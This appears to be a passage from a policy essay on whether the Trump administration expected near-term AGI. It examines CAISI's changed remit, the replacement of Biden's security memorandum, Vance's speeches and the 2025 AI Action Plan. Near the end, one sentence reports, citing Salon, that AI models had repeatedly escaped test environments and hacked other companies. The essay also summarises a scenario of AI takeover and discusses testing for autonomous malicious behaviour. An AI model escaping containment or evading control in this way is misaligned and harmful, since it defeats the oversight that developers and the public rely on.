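| Place in government | Part of NIST | Part of NIST |
| Work with companies | Main government contact for voluntary tests | Main government contact for voluntary tests and joint research |
| Dangers to test for | Cyberattacks, biological and chemical weapons, autonomous malicious behaviour, automated development of dangerous models | "Demonstrable risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical weapons" |
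| Work abroad | Helping to develop best practices for reducing risk | Opposing "burdensome and unnecessary" foreign regulation and securing American dominance of AI standards |

Lutnick announced no job cuts and no new director. FedScoop, which covers technology in the federal government, judged that the body's primary role "appears to be more or less the same". In an opinion piece, Carvao (2025) saw a shift from "long-term risk mitigation and public accountability" to innovation, speed and competitiveness. Both can be right, since the body's declared purpose changed while most of its daily work stayed the same.

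For anyone interested in AGI, the list of dangers is the most important difference. Lutnick left out autonomous malicious behaviour and automated development, the two dangers most likely to give early warning of a loss of control or a take-off. The word "demonstrable" seems to favour dangers that testers can already show over those that researchers predict.

That doesn't prove that CAISI stopped looking for them. "Such as" leaves room for other tests, and Biden's 2024 memorandum still required the institute to test for both, so CAISI's staff had two lists to work from in the summer of 2025. Lutnick also asked them to look for "backdoors and other covert, malicious behavior", but only in connection with adversaries' AI systems, so he evidently took the idea of a deceptive model seriously in the case of Chinese models. A backdoor is a hidden feature that lets somebody bypass a system's protections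 or trigger behaviour its user doesn't expect.

Britain had made a similar change in February 2025, when it renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. *From Turing to Tomorrow* (Ritchie, Anderljung and Rachman, 2025) explains that the British government founded the institute to monitor AI risks, and that the government elected in 2024 had promised to regulate the development of frontier models but hadn't yet done so. Dropping the word "safety" therefore needn't mean expecting AGI later, since British ministers dropped it while still planning to regulate AI. The new British name does still refer to a danger, though, unlike "standards and innovation" in the American one.

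### The memorandum that lasted until 2026

After Trump won the 2024 election, the Institute for Law & AI noted that he could rescind Biden's national security memorandum on his first day. It added that national security policy tends to carry over between administrations, and that parts of the memorandum seemed consistent with Trump's first-term approach. The memorandum survived, at least for a while. The deadline for the 45-day review passed in March 2025, and the host of the Just Security podcast later described the memorandum as "still in place".

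Trump replaced it on 5 June 2026, according to EPIC's *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026). It had been in force for more than 16 months under Trump and less than three under Biden.

The accompanying White House fact sheet, *President Donald J. Trump Signs Historic Directive on AI* (2026), called Biden's memorandum outdated. It said the memorandum had burdened agencies with "ideological mandates" and left the armed forces dangerously dependent on single suppliers. Neither complaint has much to do with AGI. The concern about suppliers is that a company might switch off or alter a tool that soldiers rely on, which could happen with ordinary software.

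Trump's replacement, the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), keeps several of Biden's concerns. Agencies must ensure that their AI is "reliable, robust, steerable, and controllable", and must prioritize research that makes it so. The memorandum defines controllability as the ability to monitor a system and take corrective action. Officials must also offer to help willing companies protect their models, which could include vetting staff and sharing intelligence about threats. Trump singled out the threat of malicious distillation, in which a rival trains its own model on the outputs of a stronger one. These measures would be very valuable if AGI were near, but the military would want controllable weapons even if it were not.

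The new memorandum has no equivalent of the institute's duty to test frontier models, before their release, for autonomous malicious behaviour or automated development. Trump didn't address the memorandum to the Commerce Department, which houses CAISI. He asked the National Security Agency and the director of national intelligence for standard testing methods, but these are for AI in national security work. He also ordered a classified annex, which might cover more.

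The written instructions that came closest to anticipating a take-off therefore lapsed in June 2026, not January 2025. Trump had signed a separate order on AI security three days earlier, which suggests he was still interested in dangerous models. In *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance*, Klare (2026) took the two documents as signs of a "more cautious, custodial stance".

Others read the memorandum differently. EPIC, a privacy group, thought it removed guardrails and paid only "lip service" to civil liberties. An article from the Council on Foreign Relations called it "neither deregulation nor acceleration" and saw it as an attempt to manage the government's dependence on privately owned technology. The point about dependence fits the clauses on suppliers, but it is odd to deny that the memorandum was about acceleration, since Trump wrote that his administration "will accelerate the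 development and use of AI" for national security.

### Regulation, ideology or AGI?

Trump mostly removed what he saw as regulation or ideology, whether or not it depended on AGI being near. The clearest example is that he stopped requiring companies to report whether their models could help with biological weapons or cyberattacks, but kept the government's voluntary tests for the same dangers. He presumably objected to the compulsion.

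Ideology explains much of the rest. Officials complained of ideological bias when they explained the January 2025 order, and of ideological mandates when they replaced the memorandum 16 months later. Biden's order covered discrimination as well as dangerous capabilities, and Trump revoked it in a batch of cancellations whose stated targets included diversity programmes. His officials would have objected to the discrimination provisions just as much if nobody had predicted AGI.

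Of the provisions that fitted a forecast of near-term AGI, the duty to report tests for self-replication disappeared with the rest of the reporting system, but the instructions to test for autonomous behaviour and automated development stayed in force for more than a year. Their survival suggests that Trump's officials weren't trying to rid the government of the idea that AGI was coming, since they would probably have started with those instructions. But it isn't good evidence that the officials believed in near-term AGI either, because they may just have been slow to rewrite the long and partly classified document that contained the instructions.

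The revocation is modest evidence that in January 2025 Trump wasn't planning on AGI arriving soon. A president who expected it within four years, and wanted America to build it first, would have had good reason to keep the reports coming. Trump gave them up with no replacement ready, although his officials could have asked the companies directly, since there were at most 15. More likely, nobody considered AGI at all before adding the order, which Trump had promised to revoke during his campaign, to a list of 78 cancellations.

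## What did Vance say in Paris about safety and about the technology's future?

Trump committed the United States to AI dominance in his January 2025 orders but didn't explain what that meant. Vance gave the first long explanation on 11 February, in a 15-minute speech to the AI Action Summit in Paris. He argued that excessive regulation could kill the industry, said some safety concerns still mattered, and predicted a new industrial revolution. He never mentioned AGI, and the only future year he named was 2028, in an estimate of worldwide spending on AI.

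Near the start of his speech, Vance said he had come to talk about opportunity and not about safety, "which was the title of the conference a couple of years ago". He meant the first summit in the series, which Britain hosted in 2023. The French hosts had already moved away from the focus on safety. According to the University of Arizona's *Vice President Vance Attends AI Action Summit* (2025), President Emmanuel Macron wanted an optimistic vision of AI that emphasized innovation and investment, and Vance endorsed it.

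### Four aims, and the case against regulation

Vance set out four aims, which Roll Call's *Remarks* (2025) gives in a full transcript:

- American AI would remain the world's "gold standard", and the United States would be the partner that other countries chose.
- The administration would encourage growth and oppose excessive regulation.
- American AI would be free from ideological bias and would never become a tool for "authoritarian censorship".
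- AI would create jobs in the United States and make workers more productive.

Vance's main argument against regulation was that it helps companies that are already large. He said that small firms faced endless legal costs under the EU's data protection law, and that some had blocked European users. He argued that restricting AI now would "unfairly benefit incumbents" and paralyse a very promising technology. The White House quoted this passage in its AI Action Plan that July.

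Vance said the people demanding the most aggressive regulation were very often those who already had an advantage in the market. He argued that when a huge company asks for safety rules, governments should ask whether the rules would benefit the public or the company.

That is a reasonable question about motives, but it doesn't settle whether the danger is real. Companies that make smoke alarms profit from fire codes, and fires are still dangerous. Miles Brundage made a related objection in *Emergency blog post*, which he wrote on his way home from Paris. He had worked on policy at OpenAI and left partly so that people would take his views more seriously. He shared Vance's worry about companies capturing their regulators. But he pointed out that many people outside the big companies were also warning of serious risks in the very near term, and that executives kept raising catastrophic risks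 even though they had little incentive to do so under Trump.

Vance also warned other governments against buying subsidised technology, such as surveillance cameras and 5G equipment, from authoritarian countries. He said such partnerships meant "chaining your nation to an authoritarian master" that would try to seize the nation's information infrastructure. He didn't name China, but Hodges (2025), in *Vance Outlines an Open, Forward-Looking AI Agenda*, had no doubt that he meant Beijing. The warning also promoted American technology, which was the obvious alternative.

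In the same passage, Vance promised to protect American AI and chips from "theft and misuse". Brundage took this to cover model weights or trade secrets as well as hardware, and he hoped that security would keep bipartisan support better than safety. Like Biden's rules on model weights, the promise would make sense whether or not AGI was near.

Vance returned to the subject of danger at the end of his speech, when he described holding a sword that had belonged to the Marquis de Lafayette, the French general who fought in the American Revolution. He said such weapons are dangerous in the wrong hands and "incredible tools for liberty and prosperity in the right hands". He counted AI among the things people might think of as dangerous in this way, and warned that holding back would endanger the project that Lafayette and the American founders had begun. But he added that this didn't mean "all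 concerns about safety go out the window, but focus matters".

The sword comparison works well for misuse but poorly for loss of control, because a sword can't do anything until somebody picks it up. By eliminating the risks that Vance had played down, Brundage inferred that Vance might accept light rules aimed only at the most extreme risks. Brundage acknowledged that he was reading between the lines, and Vance didn't say which concerns he would keep.

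### The declaration

More than 60 countries, including China, signed the summit's declaration, but the United States didn't. *JD Vance says AI is ‘on par with the invention of the steam engine’* (Adamson and Madhani, 2025) quotes the declaration's pledges to make AI "open, inclusive, transparent, ethical, safe, secure, and trustworthy" and sustainable for people and the planet. The signatories also promised to protect gender equality, linguistic diversity and intellectual property.

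Deseret News (2025), citing Reuters, reported that Vance refused to sign. He didn't explain the refusal in his speech, but he said the United States wanted international rules that encouraged the creation of AI rather than strangling it. He also complained about companies and governments using AI to advance social agendas. He would probably have objected both to the text's global principles and to its inclusion of gender equality and sustainability.

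Britain didn't sign the declaration either. Its government said that the text lacked practical clarity about global governance and didn't deal enough with the harder questions of national security, whereas the US government probably thought that signing would commit it to too much. We can't infer much from these refusals about when either government expected AGI, since the pledges mostly concerned access, rights and sustainability. Brundage thought that Vance's brief qualification about safety was in some respects stronger than a leaked version of the summit statement, because Vance had at least acknowledged that there was something to worry about.

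### How supporters and critics heard it

Supporters praised the speech as a rejection of European regulation. *Vice President JD Vance Resets the Global AI Agenda*, from the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, called it a "full-throated rejection" of the precautionary approach and the end of a one-month correction to Biden's "fear-based" policy. Hodges, who ran technology policy at the conservative Heritage Foundation, also liked the speech's criticism of big technology companies. Neither discussed AGI.

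European leaders gave a more mixed response. Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, said AI "has to be safe" for people to have confidence in it, but she also promised to cut red tape. Fortune's headline on Adamson and Madhani's story mistakenly attributed that promise to Vance. The starkest warning in the story came from Pierre Vandier, a French admiral at NATO, who said people would one day have to find ways to control AI "or else we will lose control of everything".

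### Did Vance make a forecast?

Vance said that the world faced a new industrial revolution, on a par with the steam engine or Bessemer steel, the first steel that could be mass-produced cheaply. "Transformative AI" usually means AI that brings about change on that scale, so Vance was predicting it.

But Vance gave no date for it, and steam took many decades to spread through British industry after James Watt patented his improved engine in 1769. When Vance said that AI was "taking off", he meant that the industry was growing, not that AI was taking off in the technical sense. He added that this growth would need much more energy infrastructure. He put AI spending in 2028 at about $700 billion, with over half likely to go to the United States. That figure doesn't imply AGI, since investors could spend that much on chatbots and image generators.

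Vance came closest to taking a position on AGI when he talked about workers. He said that AI "will never replace human beings", that its most immediate uses, in fields from law to manufacturing, would almost all supplement people's work, and that schools would teach students to manage and supervise AI tools. These predictions are hard to reconcile with AGI as OpenAI's charter defines it, because employers would have an obvious reason to replace staff whom the systems outperformed, and little need for human supervisors. If Vance meant them literally, he either expected AGI to be far off or thought that people would keep their jobs after it arrived.

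Vance may not have meant it literally. He also said that his administration would "refuse to view" AI as a technology that would inevitably automate away the labour force, which expresses an attitude more than a prediction. He had promised to put American workers first, so he could hardly have told them anything else. Brundage, who had helped build a team working on the subject, wrote that there was no plan to ensure AI would assist workers rather than replace them.

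Vance said that the future would be won by building power plants and chip factories, not by "hand-wringing about safety." He wanted the most powerful AI systems to be built in the United States with American-designed and American-made chips. At the time, factories in Taiwan made nearly all the most advanced AI chips, and a new factory takes years to build. Someone who expected the decisive moment in 2027 would probably have cared more about who got the existing chips than about where the next factories were built. Still, a government can want both, and Vance did promise to keep chips from adversaries.

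Nothing in Vance's speech depends on AGI being near. His promises about workers make somewhat more sense if AGI is distant, but the rest is consistent with AGI arriving at almost any time.

### What a diplomatic speech can show

Vance's speech to foreign governments is good evidence that he wanted them to regulate American companies less and buy more from them. It also put some commitments on record, such as a seat for workers in major policy decisions, so people could later check whether the administration had kept them.

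Vance's silence about AGI is much weaker evidence of what he privately expected. If he had believed that American companies would build AGI within three years, saying so in Paris would have frightened voters at home and given European governments a stronger reason to regulate those companies or build rivals to them. An explicit forecast would have been more informative, because he would have made it despite those risks.

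Vance's silence about AGI is only weak evidence of whether he expected it soon, as a rough calculation with invented percentages shows. Suppose a vice president who expected AGI by 2028 would leave it out of such a speech 80% of the time, and one who didn't would leave it out 95% of the time. Someone who had put the chance that Vance expected AGI by then at 25% should lower it only to about 22% after hearing him. The change stays small as long as both kinds of vice president would usually leave AGI out.

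### The "AI 2027" interview

Three months later, Douthat (2025) asked Vance directly how likely he thought it was that AI would cause a profound economic revolution while he and Trump were in office. The interview, *JD Vance on His Faith and Trump’s Most Controversial Policies*, was recorded in Rome for a New York Times podcast.

Vance gave no probability, but said that new technology more often makes people productive than replaces them. His example was bank tellers. He said people had predicted that cash machines would put tellers out of work, but there were now more of them than when the machines arrived, doing slightly different jobs. Douthat said this implied relatively slow change compared with what people were predicting, and Vance agreed.

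That is the clearest sign in 2025 that Vance did not expect AGI within Trump's term. The example holds only if AI stays limited. A cash machine took over one task and left tellers free to do others, but an AI that could do nearly all of a teller's tasks would leave much less for the teller to move on to. Vance similarly predicted that truck drivers would spend less time staring at a highway and more on the last mile of a delivery.

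Vance did worry about teenagers forming relationships with chatbots designed to keep them hooked. He also said that people could wake up "very soon" in a world with no cybersecurity, where the idea of a safe bank account was a relic. So he expected slow change in employment and possibly very fast change in hacking, neither of which requires AGI.

Vance then mentioned that he had read "the paper of the guy that you had on". The guest was Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher whom Douthat (2025) had interviewed a few days earlier in *An Interview with the Herald of the Apocalypse*. The paper was evidently *AI 2027*, a scenario that Kokotajlo and four co-authors had published in April 2025. In it, AI systems take over the work of AI research during 2027 and become superintelligent by about the end of that year, with China close behind the leading American company. The scenario has two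 endings. In one, the Americans keep racing and the AI kills nearly everyone, and in the other, they slow down and regain control.

Douthat asked whether the US government would be able to pause if AI seemed to be getting out of control. Vance said he didn't know. He feared that if the United States paused and China didn't, Americans might find themselves "enslaved to PRC-mediated AI", meaning AI controlled by the People's Republic of China.

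He neither endorsed nor rejected the scenario's dates. His answer shows that he had thought about the problem that divides its two endings, and that he took a loss of control seriously enough not to dismiss the question. But his reluctance to pause doesn't show whether he found the forecast convincing, because his fear of China would explain it either way. In the same answer, he said that the American government wasn't equipped to provide full moral leadership through the changes AI would bring, and that he hoped the Catholic Church would.

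### From sceptic to critic

In August 2025, shortly after the Action Plan appeared, Vance was still "very skeptical" that AI would destroy everyone's job, as NTD's *I Remain Very Skeptical AI Is Going to Destroy Everyone’s Job* (2025) reported. He thought trade and immigration were bigger threats to workers.

In 2026 Vance talked more about harm. In May he called Pope Leo XIV's encyclical on AI, which urged restraint, "very profound", according to Political Wire (2026), quoting NBC News. In July he told the podcaster Joe Rogan that AI could create great wealth, and he also called for workers to have a say in what happened, according to Webull's *JD Vance Says AI Could Create Massive Wealth*. By September he saw what the headline of Lotz (2026) called "spiritual dark energy" around some uses of AI.

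Later that month, when the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic called for slower development and more government oversight, Vance returned to his argument from Paris. He said the administration was concerned and wanted to "regulate smartly", but that companies begging for regulation felt like "a bit of a Trojan horse" (KJLH, *OpenAI CEO calls for AI pacing*, a radio station's copy of an ABC News report). He also said that the United States had to stay ahead in a long race with China and that Americans shouldn't be afraid, according to El Balad's *بعد دعوات المطالبة بإبطاء تطوير الذكاء الاصطناعي*, an Arabic report that cites CNN. Sunil (2026), in *JD Vance rejects calls to slow AI development*, took his remarks as a refusal, which seems fair, although Vance left room for some regulation.

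A few days later, at an event hosted by the technology podcast All-In, he compared Anthropic's Dario Amodei and OpenAI's Sam Altman to Victor Frankenstein. "If you're building Frankenstein, stop", he said, adding that if it was too late to stop, they should build defences against it. Salon's *Vance's "Frankenstein" AI defense is a blueprint for 2028* (2026) describes his tone as slightly different from Trump's, but the substance as the same.

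The remark seems inconsistent with what Vance had told Douthat. If a pause would hand the lead to China, he shouldn't want America's leading companies to stop. He was probably calling their bluff. If he had believed that Amodei and Altman were about to lose control of their systems, he would hardly have let them decide whether to stop. His remark would make more sense if he thought they were exaggerating to win favourable rules. By then, according to Salon, AI models had repeatedly escaped from test environments and hacked into other companies, which was much closer to his own warning about cybersecurity than to the gradual change he had predicted for truck drivers.

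In a later speech at Samford University in Alabama, Vance said that robots wouldn't take every job but could turn Americans into wage slaves in their own country. According to *Вэнс*, a report in the Russian newspaper Argumenty i Fakty, he also said that superintelligence could bring either widespread prosperity or extreme inequality, depending on what Americans decided. "Super Intelligence" had been the executive branch's official term for AI since September, so his use of the word may not mean that he had come to expect AI far beyond human ability.

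## What does the AI Action Plan assume about how soon AGI will come?

The AI Action Plan, which the Trump administration published on 23 July 2025, never mentions AGI. Most of its recommendations would make sense whether AGI arrived in 2028 or 2060. But it also includes several precautions that would be much more useful if AI advanced quickly. Dean Ball, the White House adviser who led the drafting, expected fast progress and has since given several reasons for leaving AGI out.

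Trump ordered the plan in January 2025, in Executive Order 14179, and three of his officials signed it: Michael Kratsios, who directs the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP); David Sacks, special adviser for AI and crypto; and Marco Rubio, as national security adviser. Its 30 short sections cover innovation, infrastructure, and diplomacy and security. Each explains an aim and recommends actions for federal agencies. According to CSET, a technology policy centre at Georgetown University, on the day the plan came out Trump signed three executive orders to put parts of it into effect. They covered permits for data centres, exports of American AI, and ideological bias in the models that the government buys, so his first binding steps did not include the precautions.

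### What the vocabulary shows

The counts below cover whole words in the full text of the White House's *America's AI Action Plan* (2025), including the title page, the opening quotation from Trump and the footnotes. They leave out other forms of a word, such as "raced", which appears once.

| Term | Count | Where it appears |
|---|---|---|
| AGI | 0 | |
| Artificial general intelligence | 0 | |
| Superintelligence | 0 | |
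| Race | 9 | Title, opening quotation, introduction (six times), section on the electricity grid |
| Dominance | 8 | Twice as part of the name of the National Energy Dominance Council |
| Safety | 1 | In "safety-critical" |

The plan is plainly framed around dominance. It hardly uses the word "safety", but it discusses many of the same dangers under "national security risks", "control" and "robustness". Five months earlier in Paris, Vance had dismissed hand-wringing about safety, which may be why the plan mostly avoids the word.

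The three zero counts are more informative. The AI Action Plan discusses the future of AI for more than 20 pages, and several of the companies it was meant to help had said publicly that they were trying to build AGI, so it would have been natural to mention AGI at least once.

The AI Action Plan describes a race to have "the largest AI ecosystem", not to reach AGI. It says that whoever has the largest ecosystem will set global standards and gain economic and military benefits. A country could have the largest ecosystem with models far short of AGI.

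### Passages that suggest gradual change

The AI Action Plan says AI is far too important to smother in bureaucracy "at this early stage". It describes the main obstacle to benefiting from AI as "limited and slow adoption", particularly in large, established organisations, and not necessarily a shortage of good models. It says health care is especially slow to adopt AI because of distrust, complicated regulation and a lack of clear standards for managing risk.

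The plan proposed correspondingly gradual remedies. Regulators such as the Food and Drug Administration would help set up sites where companies could quickly try out AI tools in return for sharing their results. NIST would bring companies and researchers together to agree on standards for fields such as energy and agriculture, and to measure how much AI raises productivity on realistic tasks. The government's summary web page, also called *America's AI Action Plan*, explains that growth, jobs and scientific advances ultimately come from "the uses of technology".

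The AI Action Plan also compares AI to "most general-purpose technologies of the past", which needed new factories and power supplies. It calls for schools to interest pupils in the trades that build data centres, such as electrical work and cooling, starting in middle school. Children who were 12 when the plan was published in July 2025 will turn 18 by July 2031.

The section on science is relevant to how fast a take-off could be. The AI Action Plan expects AI to help form hypotheses and design experiments, but adds that AI's predictions "are of little use" unless scientists can also run many more experiments. It therefore recommends investing in automated laboratories. If this is right, even a brilliant AI scientist would spend much of its time waiting for test results, at least in fields such as biology. The constraint is weaker in AI research itself, where many experiments are computer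 programs.

The AI Action Plan promises in its introduction that AI will improve Americans' lives "by complementing their work—not replacing it". Vance had said much the same in Paris. The promise was probably more a political commitment than a forecast. It is hard to reconcile with the plan's section on workers, where officials expected AI to transform work "across all industries and occupations" and recommended retraining for people who lose their jobs to it.

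These passages fit the view that AGI is decades away, but they also fit the view that very capable AI will arrive soon and take many years to change the world. Ball roughly holds the second view. He told 80,000 Hours, a nonprofit that gives career advice, that general superintelligence was on course to arrive in five to ten years, or perhaps a little longer. But he doubted that an AI could take over the world overnight, because it would need access to physical equipment, which companies and armies replace slowly. He pointed out that some American nuclear submarines won't retire until the 2050s. Someone with his views could sincerely call slow adoption the bottleneck and still expect AGI within a decade.

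### Precautions that suit fast progress

| Precaution | Who should act | What they should do |
|---|---|---|
| Research on understanding and controlling AI | DARPA (the Pentagon's research agency), with CAISI and the National Science Foundation | Start a technology development programme |
| Tests of frontier models | CAISI, with developers and expert agencies | Check for help with cyberattacks and with chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or explosive weapons |
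| High-security data centres | Pentagon, intelligence agencies, National Security Council and NIST | Write technical standards for centres that the military and intelligence agencies use |
| Intelligence on foreign frontier projects | Intelligence agencies, Energy Department, CAISI and White House offices | Collect it and share it |
| Computing in an emergency | Pentagon | Agree priority access with cloud companies |
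| Incident response | NIST and the federal cybersecurity agency | Add AI failures to standards and response playbooks |
| Biosecurity | Federally funded research institutions, and OSTP | Use DNA suppliers that screen orders and customers; help suppliers share data on suspicious customers |
| Effects on jobs | Labor Department | Set up a research hub that plans for different levels of AI impact |

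The research programme covers interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model when it produces an answer. In the plan, officials admitted that "the inner workings of frontier AI systems are poorly understood", so nobody can reliably predict how a system will behave. Researchers who fear losing control of AGI want the same research, but the officials' stated reason was narrower. They said the armed forces can't depend on unpredictable software where lives are at stake, which would be a good reason even if AI never improved again.

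The section on testing comes closest to a forecast. Officials wrote that the most powerful systems may pose new risks to national security "in the near future", and that foreign adversaries will probably soon have models with dangers like those of American ones. This implies fast progress in at least some abilities, though an AI could help someone make a pathogen without being able to do most jobs. The officials left out autonomous malicious behaviour and the automated development of dangerous models, as Lutnick did in his instructions to CAISI. CAISI would work "in partnership with" developers, who were free to refuse.

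The standards require data centres to withstand "the most determined and capable nation-state actors", but they apply only to centres that run AI for the military and intelligence agencies. Ball confirmed this in the Statecraft interview *How to Write the AI Action Plan*. A company would probably train the first AGI in its own data centre. For company data centres, the plan recommends only that agencies collaborate with developers to protect their work from hackers, disloyal staff and other threats. A government mainly worried about China stealing AGI would have put more effort into protecting the companies, although it might have needed new legal powers to make them comply.

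Intelligence on foreign projects would also matter more in a close race to AGI, because a president would want to know whether China was three months behind or three years. The AI Action Plan lists this recommendation last in its section on adoption, where few readers would look for it. When Statecraft's interviewer asked how the White House would get intelligence agencies to carry it out, Ball called it "one of the very hardest" items and said he was the wrong person for the job.

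The recommendation on emergency computing is similarly easy to miss, though CSET noticed it within days and said that it stood out from the rest of the Pentagon section, which mostly covers training and office procedures. Its stated purpose is to let the Pentagon make full use of AI "during a significant conflict", but Ball later said that he had something more dramatic in mind.

The incident-response measures aim to limit damage to critical services when AI systems fail or attackers exploit them. They would be some help against a model acting against its developer's wishes, but the plan doesn't describe that case. The biosecurity section is stricter than most of the plan. It calls for enforcement instead of letting research institutions simply attest that they use careful suppliers. Biden had already asked for a version of DNA screening in 2023.

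The jobs hub is the only part of the plan that explicitly prepares for more than one future. The Labor Department would "conduct scenario planning for a range of potential AI impact levels", which could include mass unemployment, though the plan doesn't specify how wide the range should be. For displaced workers, the plan mostly proposes retraining, which works when there are other jobs to train for, but AGI might leave few of those.

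All these measures are useful against AI that existed in 2025 or was likely to exist soon after. They suggest that the administration thought models might become dangerous quickly and wanted the government to notice if they did. But the AI Action Plan doesn't say what officials should do then, such as whom CAISI should call if it found that a model could evade human control, or who could stop the model's release.

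### What the developers had asked for

In early 2025, OSTP and the National Science Foundation invited the public to comment on what the plan should contain, and more than 10,000 people and organisations did. Anthropic said it expected "powerful AI", meaning systems whose intellectual abilities match or exceed those of Nobel Prize winners in most fields, by late 2026 or early 2027. OpenAI also told the government that American companies were approaching AGI.

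Officials left out these predictions but accepted much of what the companies and other respondents wanted. CSET lists popular requests that made it into the plan, including faster permits, support for open models (which anyone can download and modify), action against state AI laws, better security for laboratories and data centres, and research on interpretability. Several large companies had complained about a patchwork of state rules, and the AI Action Plan suggests limiting federal AI funding for states whose rules might make that funding less effective.

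Officials could easily separate Anthropic's requests from its forecast, because most of the requests were reasonable without it. They also had reason to be cautious about the forecast, since AI companies have commercial reasons to predict AGI soon. Anthropic may have been sincere, but the White House would have looked foolish if it had adopted a rival company's or a supplier's date and early 2027 had passed uneventfully.

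Because the plan left out a date for AGI, however, officials had no basis for deciding what was urgent. If Anthropic was right, the government had about 18 months to prepare, and securing the leading laboratories should have come well before apprenticeships or sequencing the genomes of wildlife on federal land. The plan does not rank its objectives by urgency. Ball later conceded that it reads more like three dozen separate objectives than a single strategy.

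The plan's most revealing omission is immigration. Many respondents, including Google, stressed that the United States needed foreign researchers to keep its lead. CSET found the omission notable but not surprising, since skilled immigration divides Trump's supporters. A government that thought the next two or three years would decide a race to AGI should have been very reluctant to pass up talented researchers. Apparently, Trump's officials either didn't think the race was urgent enough to justify a fight with his supporters over immigration, or knew they would lose that fight.

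### Ball's reasons for the silence

Ball wrote about AI policy at a think tank before joining OSTP, where he stayed about four months. He told Statecraft that his office "held the pen", so it could choose between agencies' conflicting requests, and that he personally held it for most of the process. By late April 2025, the draft was about 75% similar to the final version. He then spent two and a half months discussing it with agencies, each of which saw only the parts that concerned it until the end. White House offices saw the whole plan about a month before publication. He also used AI to simulate objections agencies might raise.

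Ball wanted actions that agencies could take immediately, with the legal powers and budgets they already had. That partly explains why the plan includes neither a crash programme to build AGI nor long-term support for millions of unemployed office workers. Both would have needed new money from Congress, so the plan couldn't have included them however soon he expected AGI.

A few weeks after the plan came out, Ball called it a "to do list" in a podcast interview, The Cognitive Revolution's *Dean W. Ball on America's AI Action Plan*. He said it didn't answer people's "burning questions" about AI in the long term, and that officials shouldn't pretend to Americans that they could. He also thought officials should describe concrete ways AI could improve ordinary people's lives instead of talking about the future in the abstract.

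Ball didn't much like the term AGI either, calling it "so nebulous as a concept". He thought true AGI would have to learn from as few examples as a person does, and he wasn't sure it was especially close. He compared human thought to a bird, which can land gracefully on a branch, and AI to an airliner, which wastes energy and needs a runway but is extremely useful. He was confident that companies would build the mental equivalent of a Boeing 737 between 2027 and 2030. Such a machine might well count as AGI under OpenAI's definition, though it wouldn't under his.

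He said a good number of his colleagues were convinced that AI would transform society, while a good number expected it to "peter out". He couldn't give proportions, because he had probably worked mostly with people in the first group. Some people were angry that the plan even mentioned nuclear fusion, which they thought would always be 30 years away. One prominent commentator called the document utopian because its introduction mentions AI helping to read ancient scrolls, although AI had already done so. Predicting AGI would presumably have annoyed more people than mentioning fusion or the scrolls did.

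The podcast's host, Nathan Labenz, asked whether officials had planned around explicit timelines, for example with a contingency plan for a 25% chance of mass unemployment beginning by 2027. Ball didn't describe any such plan. He said the only date they were certain of was the end of Trump's term on 20 January 2029, which coincided with many AI forecasts. They were also planning the power supply for data centres around 2028 to 2030. Ball said he couldn't tell how people would have planned if the dates hadn't coincided. Outsiders can't easily tell either, because an official rushing to finish before the next election looks much like one rushing to finish before AGI. Ball had wondered privately whether AI-driven growth might pay off the federal debt, but he had never heard a colleague argue that it would.

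In June 2026, Ball gave a bolder account in The Cognitive Revolution's *Dean Ball, on Joining OpenAI*. He said he had written the plan both for Washington as it was in 2025 and for the same people a little later, when they would be "30% more AGI pilled", meaning more convinced that AGI was coming. He hoped they would reread the text and understand it differently. As an example, he said the recommendation on emergency computing referred obliquely to the military commandeering all the country's data centres and linking them together in a crisis. He said the language was dull enough that most readers missed this.

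Ball also wished he had been more explicit that the plan was about "generalist agents", AI systems that can carry out many kinds of task on their own. He thought the plan should have said more about governing AI, including advice on how not to panic when "things will get scary". He said it didn't because such ideas were hard to raise inside the administration at the time, and because he thought most of them needed legislation, which the plan was not supposed to cover.

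Ball's later account deserves some caution because he had reasons to remember the plan as farsighted. When he gave it, new models had developed the hacking abilities he had predicted, and he was about to join OpenAI. In 2025 he had described the plan's unstated message differently, as confidence that American institutions could adapt without bitter conflict. But he had also stated his 2027 to 2030 forecast that year, and the plan does contain the computing passage that CSET noticed, so he probably did write with fast progress in mind.

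The administration did not necessarily share his forecast. Readers of the plan that Kratsios, Sacks and Rubio signed could not have told that its main drafter expected such powerful AI by 2030. Like Buchanan in Biden's White House, he took AGI seriously and helped to produce a policy that his more sceptical colleagues could also support.

### Was the silence a mistake?

The early reaction to the plan was mostly favourable, though Ball had expected critics to attack it from every direction. Labenz said Jake Sullivan, Biden's former national security adviser, had endorsed it on his podcast. Businesses were pleased too. In a collection of reactions kept by the American Presidency Project, Aaron Levie, who runs the software company Box, praised the plan's focus on the benefits of AI that "we're all seeing every day".

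James Pethokoukis of the American Enterprise Institute, a free-market think tank, also approved of most of the plan. In *Trump's New AI Plan Is Necessary but Insufficient*, published the day the plan came out, Pethokoukis (2025) welcomed its emphasis on building and its rejection of comprehensive regulation. But he found it "conspicuously silent" about AGI and superintelligence, and worried that this left the country vulnerable to machines that could one day outthink their creators and act against their wishes. He did not say when this might happen, only that the chance was "likely not zero".

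His argument doesn't depend on AGI coming soon. If there is even a small chance that machines will escape human control, he argued, the government should think about it in advance, just as it plans for pandemics without knowing when the next one will start. He pointed to the paper *Superintelligence Strategy*, which proposed new doctrines of deterrence, tighter controls on compute, oversight of data centres, and rigorous tests of whether AI systems pursue the goals their makers intended. He also cited RAND researchers who wanted the government to monitor frontier models.

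CSET's analysts were more comfortable with the plan's near-term focus, which they wrote was "not necessarily to the plan's detriment" because it reflected what many of the 10,000 respondents had recommended. That is a good reason to think the plan was practical and would have support, but it is a weaker reply to Pethokoukis, because respondents can agree on faster permits and still be wrong to neglect a rarer danger. Some respondents had also warned the government that very powerful AI was less than two years away.

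Ball's defence is better. He was right that a White House report couldn't settle what society should look like after AGI, and a text full of speculation might have given agencies less to do. But the AI Action Plan could have prepared for the possibility of AGI without making any forecast, by recommending that a named official decide what happens when a test reveals a dangerous model, and that agencies rehearse the decision. These recommendations would have fitted easily into a to-do list, and some of the work would have needed no new law. Pethokoukis was right about this gap, and Ball seems to have come to agree, since he wished he had included advice on not panicking.

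### What agencies had done after a year

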